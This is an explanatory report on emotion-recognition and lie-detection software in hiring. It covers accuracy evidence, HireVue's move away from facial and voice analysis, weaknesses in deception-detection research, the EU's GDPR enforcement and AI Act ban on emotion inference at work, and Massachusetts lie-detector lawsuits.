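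The earlier version also performed less well on some groups of people. The scores below are the same index, averaged over all the facial actions and multiplied by 100.

| Group | Earlier version | AFFDEX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| East Asian | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| African | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| South Asian | 76.4 | 84.3 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Aged 65 and over | 65.4 | 71.0 |

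The new version nearly closed the gap between African and white faces, but it still does much worse on older people. Even if it did equally well on every group, researchers would still have to check whether people who feel the same thing get the same emotion score to show that the emotion formula treats groups alike.

### What HireVue measured and what it dropped

In an undated help page, HireVue describes an assessment that analysed about 25,000 data points, including the applicant's words, voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speech rate. The software compared them with those of top performers in the same job. In another undated statement, HireVue said that facial expressions were a very small percentage of the characteristics its models considered, and that the models predicted job performance rather than a hiring manager's opinion.

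Training on current employees lets the model learn from job performance, which is what an employer cares about, but only from the performance of people the company has already hired. If most of the top performers share an accent or a way of smiling, the model may give higher scores to applicants who resemble them. If the company identifies its top performers from managers' ratings, the model will also learn the managers' preferences. HireVue said it tested for this kind of bias, removed the factors that caused it and retrained the model.

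In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. According to the complaint, *In re HireVue*, the company claimed that its assessments would reveal applicants' "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". HireVue stopped using video in new models in early 2020 and announced the change in January 2021.

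HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, explained in *Industry leadership* (2021) that software had become much better at analysing language, and that nonverbal data no longer added significant predictive power. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The company's chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that public criticism had also influenced the decision to drop facial analysis. He said it was adding some value, but "it wasn't worth the concern".

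These figures measure what the face added once the model already had the words. *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, from the human resources association SHRM, quotes Zuloaga as saying that what people say and what their faces do usually "align closely". A face could therefore carry some information and still be redundant. The figures are still fairly strong evidence against using facial analysis in hiring, because they come from a company that had sold the feature and had a commercial reason to find that it worked.

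HireVue dropped voice analysis in September 2021. Zuloaga (2021), in *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology*, wrote that variation in tone and pauses had not added much predictive value. She reported that the update that removed it improved prediction of job-related competencies by almost 40% on average. The update also included better transcription and a better language model, so the gain does not show that removing the voice data helped.

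The scoring that remains uses only a transcript. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), software first transcribes the applicant's speech. A language model, fine-tuned separately for each of 19 competencies such as adaptability, then turns the text into numbers. Another model, which learned from trained raters' assessments of similar answers, converts those numbers into a score. HireVue now reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its scores and those of expert raters across 99,411 answers. A separate product, AI Interviewer, still analyses sound to score applicants' fluency and pronunciation in English.

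A correlation of 0.69 means the software's scores account for about 48% of the variation in the raters' scores. The software agrees closely with people who watched or read an interview, but HireVue's older models were built to predict job performance. The recruiters in the study by Zhang and colleagues may largely have been rating how well the interview went. If HireVue's raters did the same, the software will consistently reproduce their impressions of the interview.

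The outside audit that HireVue published in 2021 examined fairness, so it did not settle whether the software works. The auditors looked at one representative assessment for early-career applicants and found that it worked as advertised on fairness. They also found that minority applicants were more likely to give very short answers, which the software had difficulty scoring and more often passed to human reviewers.

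### Whether a scowl means anger

HireVue's figures concern job performance, which is a separate matter from whether a face reveals an emotion at all. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough review of that second question. It covers research on adults in several cultures, infants, children and people blind from birth, and assesses each emotion for reliability (for example, whether angry people usually scowl) and specificity (whether people scowl only when they are angry).

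People scowl when angry, smile when happy and frown when sad more often than chance. But Barrett and colleagues concluded that these links were too weak, and varied too much between people, cultures and situations, to diagnose an emotion from a face. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35% for urban cultures, including partial scowls. Angry people may also cry, smile or widen their eyes, and people scowl when they are not angry, for instance when concentrating.

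Whether 25% or 35% of angry people scowl, software that treats a scowl as anger will miss most angry people. It will also label many others as angry, because it has to infer the feeling from the face. Suppose that 5% of applicants are angry during an interview, that 25% of the angry ones scowl, and that 10% of the others scowl because they are thinking. The 5% and 10% are invented. Among 2,000 applicants, 25 angry people and 190 others will scowl, so only about 12% of those who scowl are angry. If 35% of angry applicants scowl, this rises to about 16%. The result depends much more on how many of the other applicants scowl, and an interview gives people plenty of reason to concentrate.

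Barrett's team also studied famous actors' portrayals of emotions. If each emotion had its own expression, actors should scowl whenever they play anger and at no other time. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, the actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces, and similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion. Actors may not feel the emotions they portray, but they are trying to make them clear to an audience, which ought to make their expressions more consistent than an applicant's.

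A loose link between facial expressions and emotions can still be useful to advertisers, for whom Affectiva's software was mainly developed. Bishay and colleagues built a measure of sentimentality by comparing viewers' faces across 15 sentimental commercials and 15 others, using 4,650 videos, and judged it by how well it separated the commercials. If hundreds of people watch each commercial, the software can misread many of them and the errors will still tend to average out, but this doesn't help an employer deciding about one applicant.

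### Why lie detection software does well on its own data

Research on automatic lie detection has a similar weakness, which is easiest to see in the most widely used video collection, a set of 121 clips from public court trials, 61 deceptive and 60 truthful. Its creators trained software on the speakers' words and on expressions and gestures that people had coded by hand. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports that the software was right 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 62% for human observers.

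A score of 75% on only 121 clips has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the worst versions of the software may have been no better than the human observers, and the best only slightly better.

The way researchers divide the clips can also inflate the score. The study that introduced the court collection used leave-one-out testing, in which software trains on every clip except one, predicts that one, and repeats this for each clip. This keeps the test clip out of the training data, but not necessarily the person in it. If the same defendant lies in two clips, the software can learn to recognise the defendant, the courtroom or the camera angle and classify the second clip correctly without detecting a lie. Researchers call this leakage, and they can prevent it by putting all of a person's clips on the same side of the split, which usually lowers the score. Employers always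 need this stricter test because their applicants are not in the training data.

The labels on the court clips may also be wrong, because researchers based them on the evidence and the verdict, and a guilty verdict does not establish that every statement in a particular clip was false. Staged recordings avoid this problem but are less realistic. *LoRA-like Calibration for Multimodal Deception Detection using ATSFace Data* (2023) uses recordings of 36 people, mainly university students. Each answered some general questions truthfully, then invented a story about a topic such as an internship or a trip, and then told a true story on another topic. The researchers could be fairly sure which stories were invented. But the invented story always came before the true one, so software could pick up on people settling in or getting bored, and the participants had nothing to lose.

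It is unclear which way the low stakes of staged studies bias their results. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) notes that signs of lying are more pronounced when someone lies face to face with a lot at risk, which would mean that staged studies underestimate what software can do in a real interview. Polygraph examiners make the same argument. The reply in both cases is that an honest applicant who badly wants the job is also nervous.

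Written lies are easier to collect, but studies of them have different problems. A quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the same set of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fakes. Software can score well on this set by distinguishing travellers from paid writers. Loconte and colleagues also estimated that models do 5.7 percentage points better when researchers only instruct people to lie than when researchers can verify each statement. Predicted accuracy was 80.5% for data from online experiments but 62% for experiments done in person, and the uncertainty range for the in-person figure (45% to 76%) includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

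Individual signs of lying in text are weak. Older methods that counted particular kinds of words were right about 55% of the time, and counting the verifiable details in a statement was right about 60% of the time. The signs also vary between cultures. In research cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, liars from individualistic cultures used "I" and "me" less than truthful people did, while liars from collectivist cultures used them more. People speaking a second language tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts, as liars are supposed to do. Software trained on native speakers could therefore flag an applicant interviewing in their second language as dishonest.

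### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems give video and sound to large AI models, which return a verdict with written reasons. *DecepGPT* (2026) presents one that beat earlier specialised systems by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points on three video collections. It was tested on material from the same collections it was trained on, so the gains do not show how well it would work on other material, such as job interviews.

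*DeceptionX* (2026) describes a similar system that was right 70.1% of the time when tested on familiar material from DOLOs, one of the same video collections. If it caught 70% of liars and cleared 70% of honest people, and one applicant in ten lied, about four in five of the people it flagged would be honest. The system also outperformed specialised competitors in most tests on unfamiliar collections, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. This is weak support, because a system can outperform its competitors and still be wrong too often to use.

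Both sets of developers present the written reasons as an advantage over systems that give only a label. The reasons would help a recruiter if they described how the model tells lies from truth. Velutharambath and colleagues examined the explanations that language models gave for their mistakes, and found that the models relied on whether a statement was factually correct and whether it sounded like a personal opinion. Neither has much to do with lying. For example, someone who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth, but writes the opposite to seem educated, is being deceptive even though the statement is true.

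In one study, participants wrote arguments for a given statement, first in German and later in English, and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief. In two of the three collections of texts, the researchers asked about beliefs both before and after the writing, in case writing the argument changed the participant's opinion. None of the usual linguistic signs of lying had a meaningful correlation with deception. Models that did well on older collections performed close to chance on these texts.

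This may be an unusually hard test, because arguing for an assigned position is closer to a school debate than to inventing a previous job, and an invented job might leave more traces. Still, the result suggests that some of the earlier success came from quirks of the collections. Language models, including larger ones, also had a strong tendency to call texts truthful. When asked to reason step by step, they leaned towards calling texts deceptive instead. An employer could therefore change how many applicants such a model labels deceptive by rewording the instructions.

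Loconte and colleagues found that large language models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical methods. Their search ended in March 2025, so they did not cover the much stronger models released since, and most of the studies they covered had prompted the models without training them for the task. Later models might do better, but they still could not detect a lie from a text that contains no trace of it.

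AI models have become good at answering general questions about emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people in the original studies. These tests have set questions with agreed answers. A model that knows how most people would feel in a given situation may still not know how a particular applicant feels, and nobody in an interview records the applicant's actual feelings.

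Transcription and the detection of facial actions have clearly improved. Zuloaga wrote that transcription software commonly got 20% to 25% of words wrong a few years before 2021, and HireVue now reports an error rate below 10% in English. Detection of facial actions has improved more for groups that earlier software served badly. Researchers still mostly lack reliable information about who was lying or what people felt. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) is an attempt to bring existing text collections together. One collection, of product reviews, comes from a study that controlled for where the reviews were written and whether the writer owned the product, the kind of confound that affects the hotel reviews. Pooling will make it easier to test models on unfamiliar data, but it won't correct wrong labels.

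### The case for the software

Defenders of these tools argue that critics test signals one at a time, while a good system combines them. There is some evidence for this. The 74.4% average for text software is well above the 55% to 60% for single signs, and Loconte and colleagues think combining signs is part of the reason. But another signal helps only if it adds information, and HireVue found that faces and voices added very little to words.

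The argument for emotion-reading software is more promising if the software can take context into account. Barrett and colleagues object mainly to reading emotions from the face alone, and a model that also has the question and the answer might be able to tell a puzzled frown from an angry one. The 2025 and 2026 results don't show that models can do this with real applicants, though, and it would be hard to test without a record of how the applicants felt.

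Vendors make their strongest case by comparing software with human interviewers. HireVue argues that an interviewer's judgment can vary with the time of day, so equally able applicants may get different results, while its software asks everyone the same questions and applies the same criteria. Parker told SHRM that some customers interview thousands of people a day, which no team of interviewers could do consistently. HireVue has also said that its older assessments predicted job performance better than human evaluators. People are poor at detecting lies. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* cites an accuracy of about 59% for trained forensic professionals, and Loconte and colleagues conclude that software already does better than unaided human judgment.

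Consistency is an advantage, but it makes software's scores reliable without making them valid. Software that misreads people who stutter will misread them in every interview, and Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that it may be hard to know whether such an effect exists. Human interviewers who are bad at spotting lies also do less harm if nobody asks them to judge honesty. Employers can avoid much of the inconsistency of human interviews by asking everyone the same questions and training people to score the answers, which is the process HireVue's current software imitates. The comparison with human interviewers therefore gives much stronger support for scoring what applicants say about their work than for inferring what they feel.

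Facial analysis has one remaining use that does not depend on inferring emotions, which is counting smiles. A shop may want staff who smile at customers, and Zuloaga told SHRM that smiling might matter in some of these jobs. However, applicants would be smiling at a webcam, with no customer present. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics who used to work in human resources, pointed out in the same article that expressions vary with culture and disability, and that applicants can fake them.

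## How Europe came to ban emotion inference at work, 2018 to 2024

European law covered emotion-reading software before anyone proposed to ban it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, governs most uses of information about an identifiable person, including information that software infers. It has no specific rule on emotions, so regulators at first had to rely on its general duties. In 2024 EU legislators banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

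### Inferred feelings under the GDPR

An emotion score is personal data only if someone can connect it to a particular person. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by the age, gender and mood of passers-by. The billboard did not identify them, so on this view the GDPR did not apply. An employer that scores a job interview knows the applicant's name, so the GDPR applies.

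The employer then needs a lawful basis for using the data. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse someone who controls their job. Illinois, by contrast, lets employers make consent a condition of employment. The main alternative in Europe is "legitimate interests", which allows an employer to use the data unless the interests of the people affected outweigh its own. Those people also have a right to object.

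The GDPR prohibits processing health data, and biometric data used to uniquely identify a person, unless a specific exception applies. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that reading emotion from a face or voice usually falls outside this prohibition, because employers identify applicants by other means, such as their names. Health data include any information about a person's physiological state, so heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance qualify. A polygraph chart would therefore have more protection than a video analysis used to infer the same fear. The inferred emotion itself is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, whatever data the software uses.

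The duty to inform people is also weaker for inferred data. An employer has to disclose the purpose of the processing and the category of data, such as "emotion data", but does not have to tell an applicant that the software rated them as angry. To find out, the applicant would have to think to request a copy of their data.

Unlike the Illinois biometric law, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga see a serious conflict between this requirement and emotion inference. They cite a test of eight commercial programs that recognised emotional expressions correctly only 48% to 62% of the time, and did worse on spontaneous expressions than posed ones. It is less clear how the requirement applies to an estimate, because an employer could argue that it has accurately recorded the software's output, whatever the applicant felt. But the EU's Court of Justice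 has indicated that the standard depends on why an organisation collected the data, and an employer that buys an anger score presumably wants to know whether the applicant is angry.

Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga also think that scoring applicants' emotions breaches the GDPR's fairness principle, because employers have power over applicants and the scoring affects their chance of getting a job. They concede that a human interviewer who judges emotions can cause similar problems.

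Before using data in a way likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. The employer is normally responsible for this, not the vendor, because the employer decides what to use the software for. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions, but only those "based solely on automated" processing, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains. An employer can therefore argue that this rule does not apply if a recruiter reviews each score.

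### The Budapest Bank case

The Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH) applied these duties to emotion software in a decision against Budapest Bank on February 8, 2022. It had learned during another investigation that the bank was analysing customer service calls. The new investigation covered calls from May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

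The bank recorded every call, and each night software analysed the recordings. It searched for keywords, estimated the caller's emotional state, and measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The software then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and senior employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It also used the results to rate its call centre staff, so the case concerned workers as well as customers.

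Callers knew nothing about this. The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and the prevention of complaints, but contained no useful information about voice analysis. The bank said that describing the analysis would have made the introduction to each call too long.

The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in keeping customers and working efficiently. NAIH's *Annual report 2021* explains why the authority found that the bank had no lawful basis. The bank had classed the analysis as high risk in its own impact assessment, partly because it could be used to profile or score people, but had proposed no real measures to reduce the risk. It stated in its documents that customers could object, although it had known for years that they could not. When weighing the interests, it had considered only whether the analysis served its own purposes, not whether it was proportionate or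 what it meant for callers. NAIH concluded that writing an assessment does not by itself satisfy the law.

The bank had also breached its duties to use data only for stated purposes, inform people clearly, let them object and build safeguards into the system. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH classed the callbacks as partly marketing because the bank wanted to retain customers. People have a specific right to object to the use of their data for marketing.

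NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions but let it keep analysing calls in other ways if it complied with the GDPR. The bank had to limit its analysis of employees to what was necessary and tell them exactly what consequences it could have. NAIH also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), which the law firm CMS still lists as Hungary's highest GDPR fine.

According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), NAIH also found that the software did not predict customers' emotions accurately. It held that organisations may use AI to assess emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the potential harm, such as some treatment of patients. NAIH warned more generally that the results of AI analysis are hard to confirm and may be biased, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022),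 a summary on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities.

Poor accuracy weakened the bank's defence, because unreliable software can hardly justify an intrusion into people's feelings. But NAIH did not treat it as a violation in itself, and the EDPB's list of the articles the bank breached does not include the accuracy principle. A more accurate system would have helped the bank's argument, but callers would still have been uninformed and unable to object.

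In its decision, NAIH did not treat the voice data as biometric data with special protection, which fits Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga's reading. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that NAIH also required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. Lewis Silkin reported that NAIH had found automated decision-making, but the GDPR's rule on such decisions is not among the articles the bank breached, and bank employees chose which customers to call.

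### A lie detector for travellers

Meanwhile, the EU gave the iBorderCtrl project €4.5 million to develop and test a "video lie detector" for travellers at its borders. The software analysed tiny facial movements to infer whether someone was lying.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, wanted to see the project's documents on ethics and legality. In March 2019 he sued the Research Executive Agency, the EU body that managed the funding. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled partly in his favour in December 2021. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the court gave the public access to passages that discussed the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but let the agency withhold other information to protect commercial interests.

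Breyer lost his appeal in September 2023, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*. Patrick Breyer's *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* reports that the first ruling had already forced the release of many documents, some redacted. Still, commercial secrecy can keep outsiders from checking a publicly funded lie detector. An applicant would probably find it even harder to learn how a private vendor tested its interview software.

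### From a duty to inform to a ban

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The draft required anyone using an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), pointed out that data protection law already required this when the system used personal data, and found it hard to tell what the Commission intended. The draft also classed software for screening job applicants as high risk, so it would have had to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and documentation. Employers could still have inferred emotions with software that met these requirements.

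Two months later, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asked for much more. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be banned, except for specified uses such as health and research. NAIH cited this opinion in its Budapest Bank decision the following February.

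The two bodies also recommended a ban on AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and gave the polygraph as an example. Such a rule would have gone further than any of the US lie detector or biometric laws, because a vendor would probably have had to prove that its product worked before selling it. Legislators did not adopt the recommendation. Apart from their concerns about accuracy, the two bodies considered it an affront to human dignity for a computer to classify a person's future behaviour regardless of that person's free will.

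The European Parliament's 2023 position supported a ban on emotion recognition, but only in four settings. Its broad definition of emotion recognition included inferring "thoughts" and "states of mind" from signals such as movements, pulse and voice. The final Act dropped those two terms and no longer banned use by police and border guards.

| Stage | Where the main rule applied | What it required |
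|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Everywhere | Users must tell the people exposed |
| Data protection bodies' opinion, June 2021 | Everywhere | Ban, except for specified uses such as health and research |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Policing, border management, work and education | Ban; emotion recognition elsewhere is high risk |
| Final Act, 2024 | Work and education | Ban, except for medical and safety reasons; emotion recognition elsewhere is high risk |

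The final ban mentions emotions but not intentions. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) notes that the ban also omits the reference to biometric data found in the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Both omissions have caused disputes over what the ban covers.

Legislators gave two kinds of reason for the ban in recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The first is scientific. The recital refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, as quoted in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), and lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which means that a result from one group or situation may not hold in another. Barrett and colleagues had named the same three shortcomings in the research on facial expressions. The second is the power that employers and schools have over workers and students,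 who can lose a job or a grade because of an intrusive and possibly mistaken reading of their feelings and are poorly placed to object.

The imbalance of power explains why the ban singles out work and education better than the scientific argument does, and the Future of Privacy Forum regards it as the main reason for the ban. Software that mistakes concentration for anger in a job interview will make the same mistake in a shop, and it is no more reliable when an employer uses it for safety. But a traveller at a border or a suspect in a police station has even less freedom to refuse than a job applicant. The ban probably omits police and border guards more because of what EU governments would accept than because of either argument.

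Legislators did not exempt systems that pass a good validation study, which suggests that their objection was not only scientific. An accurate emotion detector might be fairer to workers than an inaccurate one, but it would also give employers more power over them, because workers could no longer keep their feelings to themselves.

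## Massachusetts lawsuits treating AI hiring tools as lie detectors, 2023 to 2026

While EU institutions negotiated their ban, lawyers in Massachusetts tried to apply a much older law to similar software. The state's ban on lie detectors in employment covers more than the polygraph, and since 1986 the statute has required every job application to include a notice of the ban. According to Jones Day's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* (2024), few people sued over a missing notice until April 2023, when applicants filed two proposed class actions. One applicant sued the retailer TJX but dropped the case within weeks. In the other case, Brendan Baker sued CVS.

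### What the judge decided in *Baker*

Baker claimed that his HireVue interview was an unlawful lie detector test and that CVS's application form lacked the required notice. CVS asked Judge Saris to dismiss only the notice claim. In the February 2024 ruling in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, Saris noted that CVS did not challenge the other claim, so it went ahead without any ruling on whether the interview was a lie detector test. Some law firms described the ruling as if it covered both claims. ArentFox Schiff's headline warned that using new technology to vet applicants can violate the lie detector law, and Parker Poe reported that the court had refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

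CVS probably concentrated on the notice because more money depended on it. Baker wanted to represent everyone who had applied for a CVS job in Massachusetts, and only some of them had taken a HireVue interview. His lawyers said more than $5 million was at stake, which would require more than 10,000 violations at the minimum award of $500.

CVS argued that the missing notice had done Baker no harm. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. The Supreme Court had often treated the denial of legally required information as an injury, but *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made this rule less clear. In that case, a man received his credit file in two mailings, the second without the required summary of his rights. The Court found no injury because he had received the information, though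 in the wrong format, and could point to no consequence. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether someone who never received the information must also show that this had a consequence.

Saris held that Baker had standing even on the stricter view, because he had gone on to take the interview. The notice would not have told him that the interview was a lie detector test, but it would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". The connection is loose, since Baker would have had to read a sentence about lie detectors and then suspect that a video interview was one. Saris added in a footnote that applicants who never took the interview "may well be in a different boat", anticipating most of the later rulings on the notice.

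According to HR Dive, the two sides told the court on July 17, 2024 that they had reached a tentative settlement. Nobody had tested Baker's evidence that the software judged honesty, and parts of it look weak. The *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* quotes the phrase "innate sense of integrity and honor", which HireVue used to describe a responsible employee, not what its software can detect. HireVue also told employers that video interviewing could "scale your lie detection", but this may have meant only that recruiters could watch more applicants and judge for themselves. A HireVue patent lists honesty and reliability among more than 20 qualities that an interview might cover, alongside energy and economy.

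The sample questions were better evidence. One asked whether the applicant would report a colleague who falsified reports to look more productive, even if it meant losing the relationship. A numerical score for the answer comes close to an opinion on the applicant's honesty. But the complaint listed these as questions HireVue could ask and did not identify which ones CVS had asked Baker.

### A tool that could judge honesty

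Mozart Saint Cyr applied to JPMorgan in 2023 and 2024 and, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, alleged that the bank asked him to complete a HireVue interview. His lawyers made the same two claims as Baker's lawyers. Unlike CVS, JPMorgan challenged the claim that the interview was a lie detector test, and a federal judge dismissed that claim in October 2025.

The judge accepted that a HireVue interview could be a lie detector test if an employer used it as one. The long extract in *Employment* explains that, on this reasoning, almost anything could be. An employer who believed that people with certain IQs were deceitful, and gave applicants an IQ test to find them, would probably break the law despite the "apparent silliness" of the idea. HireVue's statements about detecting lies therefore mattered only if they made it plausible that JPMorgan had bought the interviews for that purpose.

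Saint Cyr's complaint did not get that far. HireVue often sets its scoring criteria with the employer, so its customers may use the interviews for many lawful purposes, and the judge saw no sign that lie detection was the main purpose. On this point, the judge quoted wording that helped the employer but had also appeared in Baker's complaint, which credited it to Hinkle's 2021 article arguing that such interviews are illegal.

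This standard is hard for applicants to meet. The best evidence of an employer's purpose is in its vendor contract, settings and emails, which an applicant can usually demand only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. But the judge's concern was also reasonable, because a looser standard would let anyone who had taken any kind of test start a class action and force the employer to search its records.

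The judge dismissed the lie detector claim, found that Saint Cyr had no standing to sue over the notice in federal court, and sent the notice claim back to state court. The case then reached the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts. At the hearing on July 28, 2026, the judges seemed to doubt that the tool was the kind of lie detector test the law bans, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, and judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict their decision. A ruling would bind federal trial judges in Massachusetts, but the state's highest court has the final word on what a state law means.

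### Applicants who took no test

Within two months of the CVS settlement, the law firm that had represented Baker filed two more notice cases in state court, where Article III does not apply. Other applicants filed similar cases. In *Ababio v. Nike*, a judge of the Suffolk Superior Court, a state trial court in Boston, considered four of these cases together, against Nike, Bloomingdale's, Warby Parker and Walmart. None of the four companies used lie detectors in hiring, and the applicants complained only that the application forms lacked the notice.

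The statute lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue. *Judge: job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the companies argued this right covered only people an employer had tested or asked to take a test. They relied on a 2016 decision of the same court, *Auguste v. G4S Solutions*. Judge Barry-Smith rejected this argument, as Saris had in *Baker*, because the notice rule is part of the subsection that people may sue under.

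The companies won on a different ground. Barry-Smith concluded from how courts had read "person aggrieved" in other Massachusetts laws that an applicant must show a harm that is not speculative and is "more than minimal or slightly appreciable". The applicants objected that this amounted to applying the federal rule in state court. Barry-Smith held that the missing notice had infringed their rights but had "no actual impact", because there was no test to warn them about. The $500 minimum award did not remove the need to show harm.

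The employment lawyer Kevin Merritt told Murphy that the ruling might leave the notice requirement with no purpose, since applicants could now sue over it only if the employer had also misused a lie detector. The objection is strongest for applicants who do not know they were tested. Software can score a recording without their noticing, and without a notice they are unlikely to find out enough to sue. But awarding thousands of people $500 each because a company failed to warn them about something it never did would have little to do with lie detectors. Employers who leave the notice out still take some risk, because the statute also provides for criminal penalties.

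For now, under *Saint Cyr* and *Ababio*, the notice claim depends on the lie detector claim in both federal and state court. Applicants therefore have more reason to argue that an ordinary hiring tool is a lie detector. Another Superior Court judge could still disagree with Barry-Smith.

### Two job questionnaires

In February 2026, judges reached opposite results in cases about two questionnaires. On February 5, a Massachusetts judge dismissed a proposed class action against AT&T. The applicant had argued that an instruction to answer honestly turned a job assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*). But an employer can ask for honest answers without claiming to be able to tell whether it got them. If the instruction alone made an assessment a lie detector test, many questionnaires would be illegal.

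Thirteen days later, Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Justin Korn's proposed class action against Amazon. According to The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*, Korn had completed Amazon's "Workstyle Assessment", which asked applicants to rate statements about planning, persistence, reliability and emotional awareness. These are ordinary topics for a personality questionnaire, and nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that Amazon recorded faces or voices.

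Korn's claim survived because of what Amazon had told applicants. Amazon said it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", such as attempts to "plagiarize, fabricate, or use outside assistance", HR Dive reported. It added that suspicious behaviour would affect the current application and possibly future ones. Young found these statements sufficient, at that stage, to plausibly bring the questionnaire within the statute, which covers written examinations as well as devices. As in *Baker*, the ruling did not hold that the test was illegal.

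Of Amazon's three examples, only fabrication clearly concerns honesty about oneself. Plagiarism and outside help are forms of cheating, and an employer that looks for copied answers may only want to know who wrote them. But copying an answer is still deceptive, and the statute does not limit deception to false statements about the applicant's past. On this reading, it could also cover software that checks whether an applicant used a chatbot to write an answer. Young did not need to decide how far the definition goes, because Amazon's statement mentioned fabrication.

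The two rulings are easy to reconcile because AT&T allegedly asked for honesty, while Amazon allegedly said it checked for dishonesty and would act on what it found. *Korn* is also more consistent with *Saint Cyr* than their different outcomes suggest. Saint Cyr relied on a vendor's public statements, while Korn relied on what the employer had told its own applicants about how it would use the results.

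### Purpose, capability and marketing

Lawyers in these cases have argued, in effect, for three ways to decide whether a tool is a lie detector test. A court could look at the employer's purpose in using it, at what the tool can do, or at what the vendor or employer claims it can do. The statute's wording gives some support to the first and the third, since it covers tests that someone operates or uses "for the purpose of purporting to assist" in detecting deception.

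The readings lead to different results for software that scores applicants for "reliability". The word may mean only that someone turns up on time, or it may also include not stealing. HireVue has used it both ways, listing reliability separately from honesty in its patent but using "reliable" and "integrity" in the same description of a responsible employee. The table compares different ways a vendor might sell one such tool and an employer might use it.

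| How the tool is sold and used | Purpose | Capability | Marketing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor promises punctual staff, and the employer wants punctual staff | Not covered | Covered if the scores also track honesty | Not covered |
| The vendor promises punctual staff, but the employer uses low scores to reject likely thieves | Covered | Covered if the scores also track honesty | Not covered |
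| The vendor promises to expose liars, but the employer only wants punctual staff | Not covered | Covered if the scores also track honesty | Covered |
| The vendor promises to expose liars, the employer wants that too, and the scores are random | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

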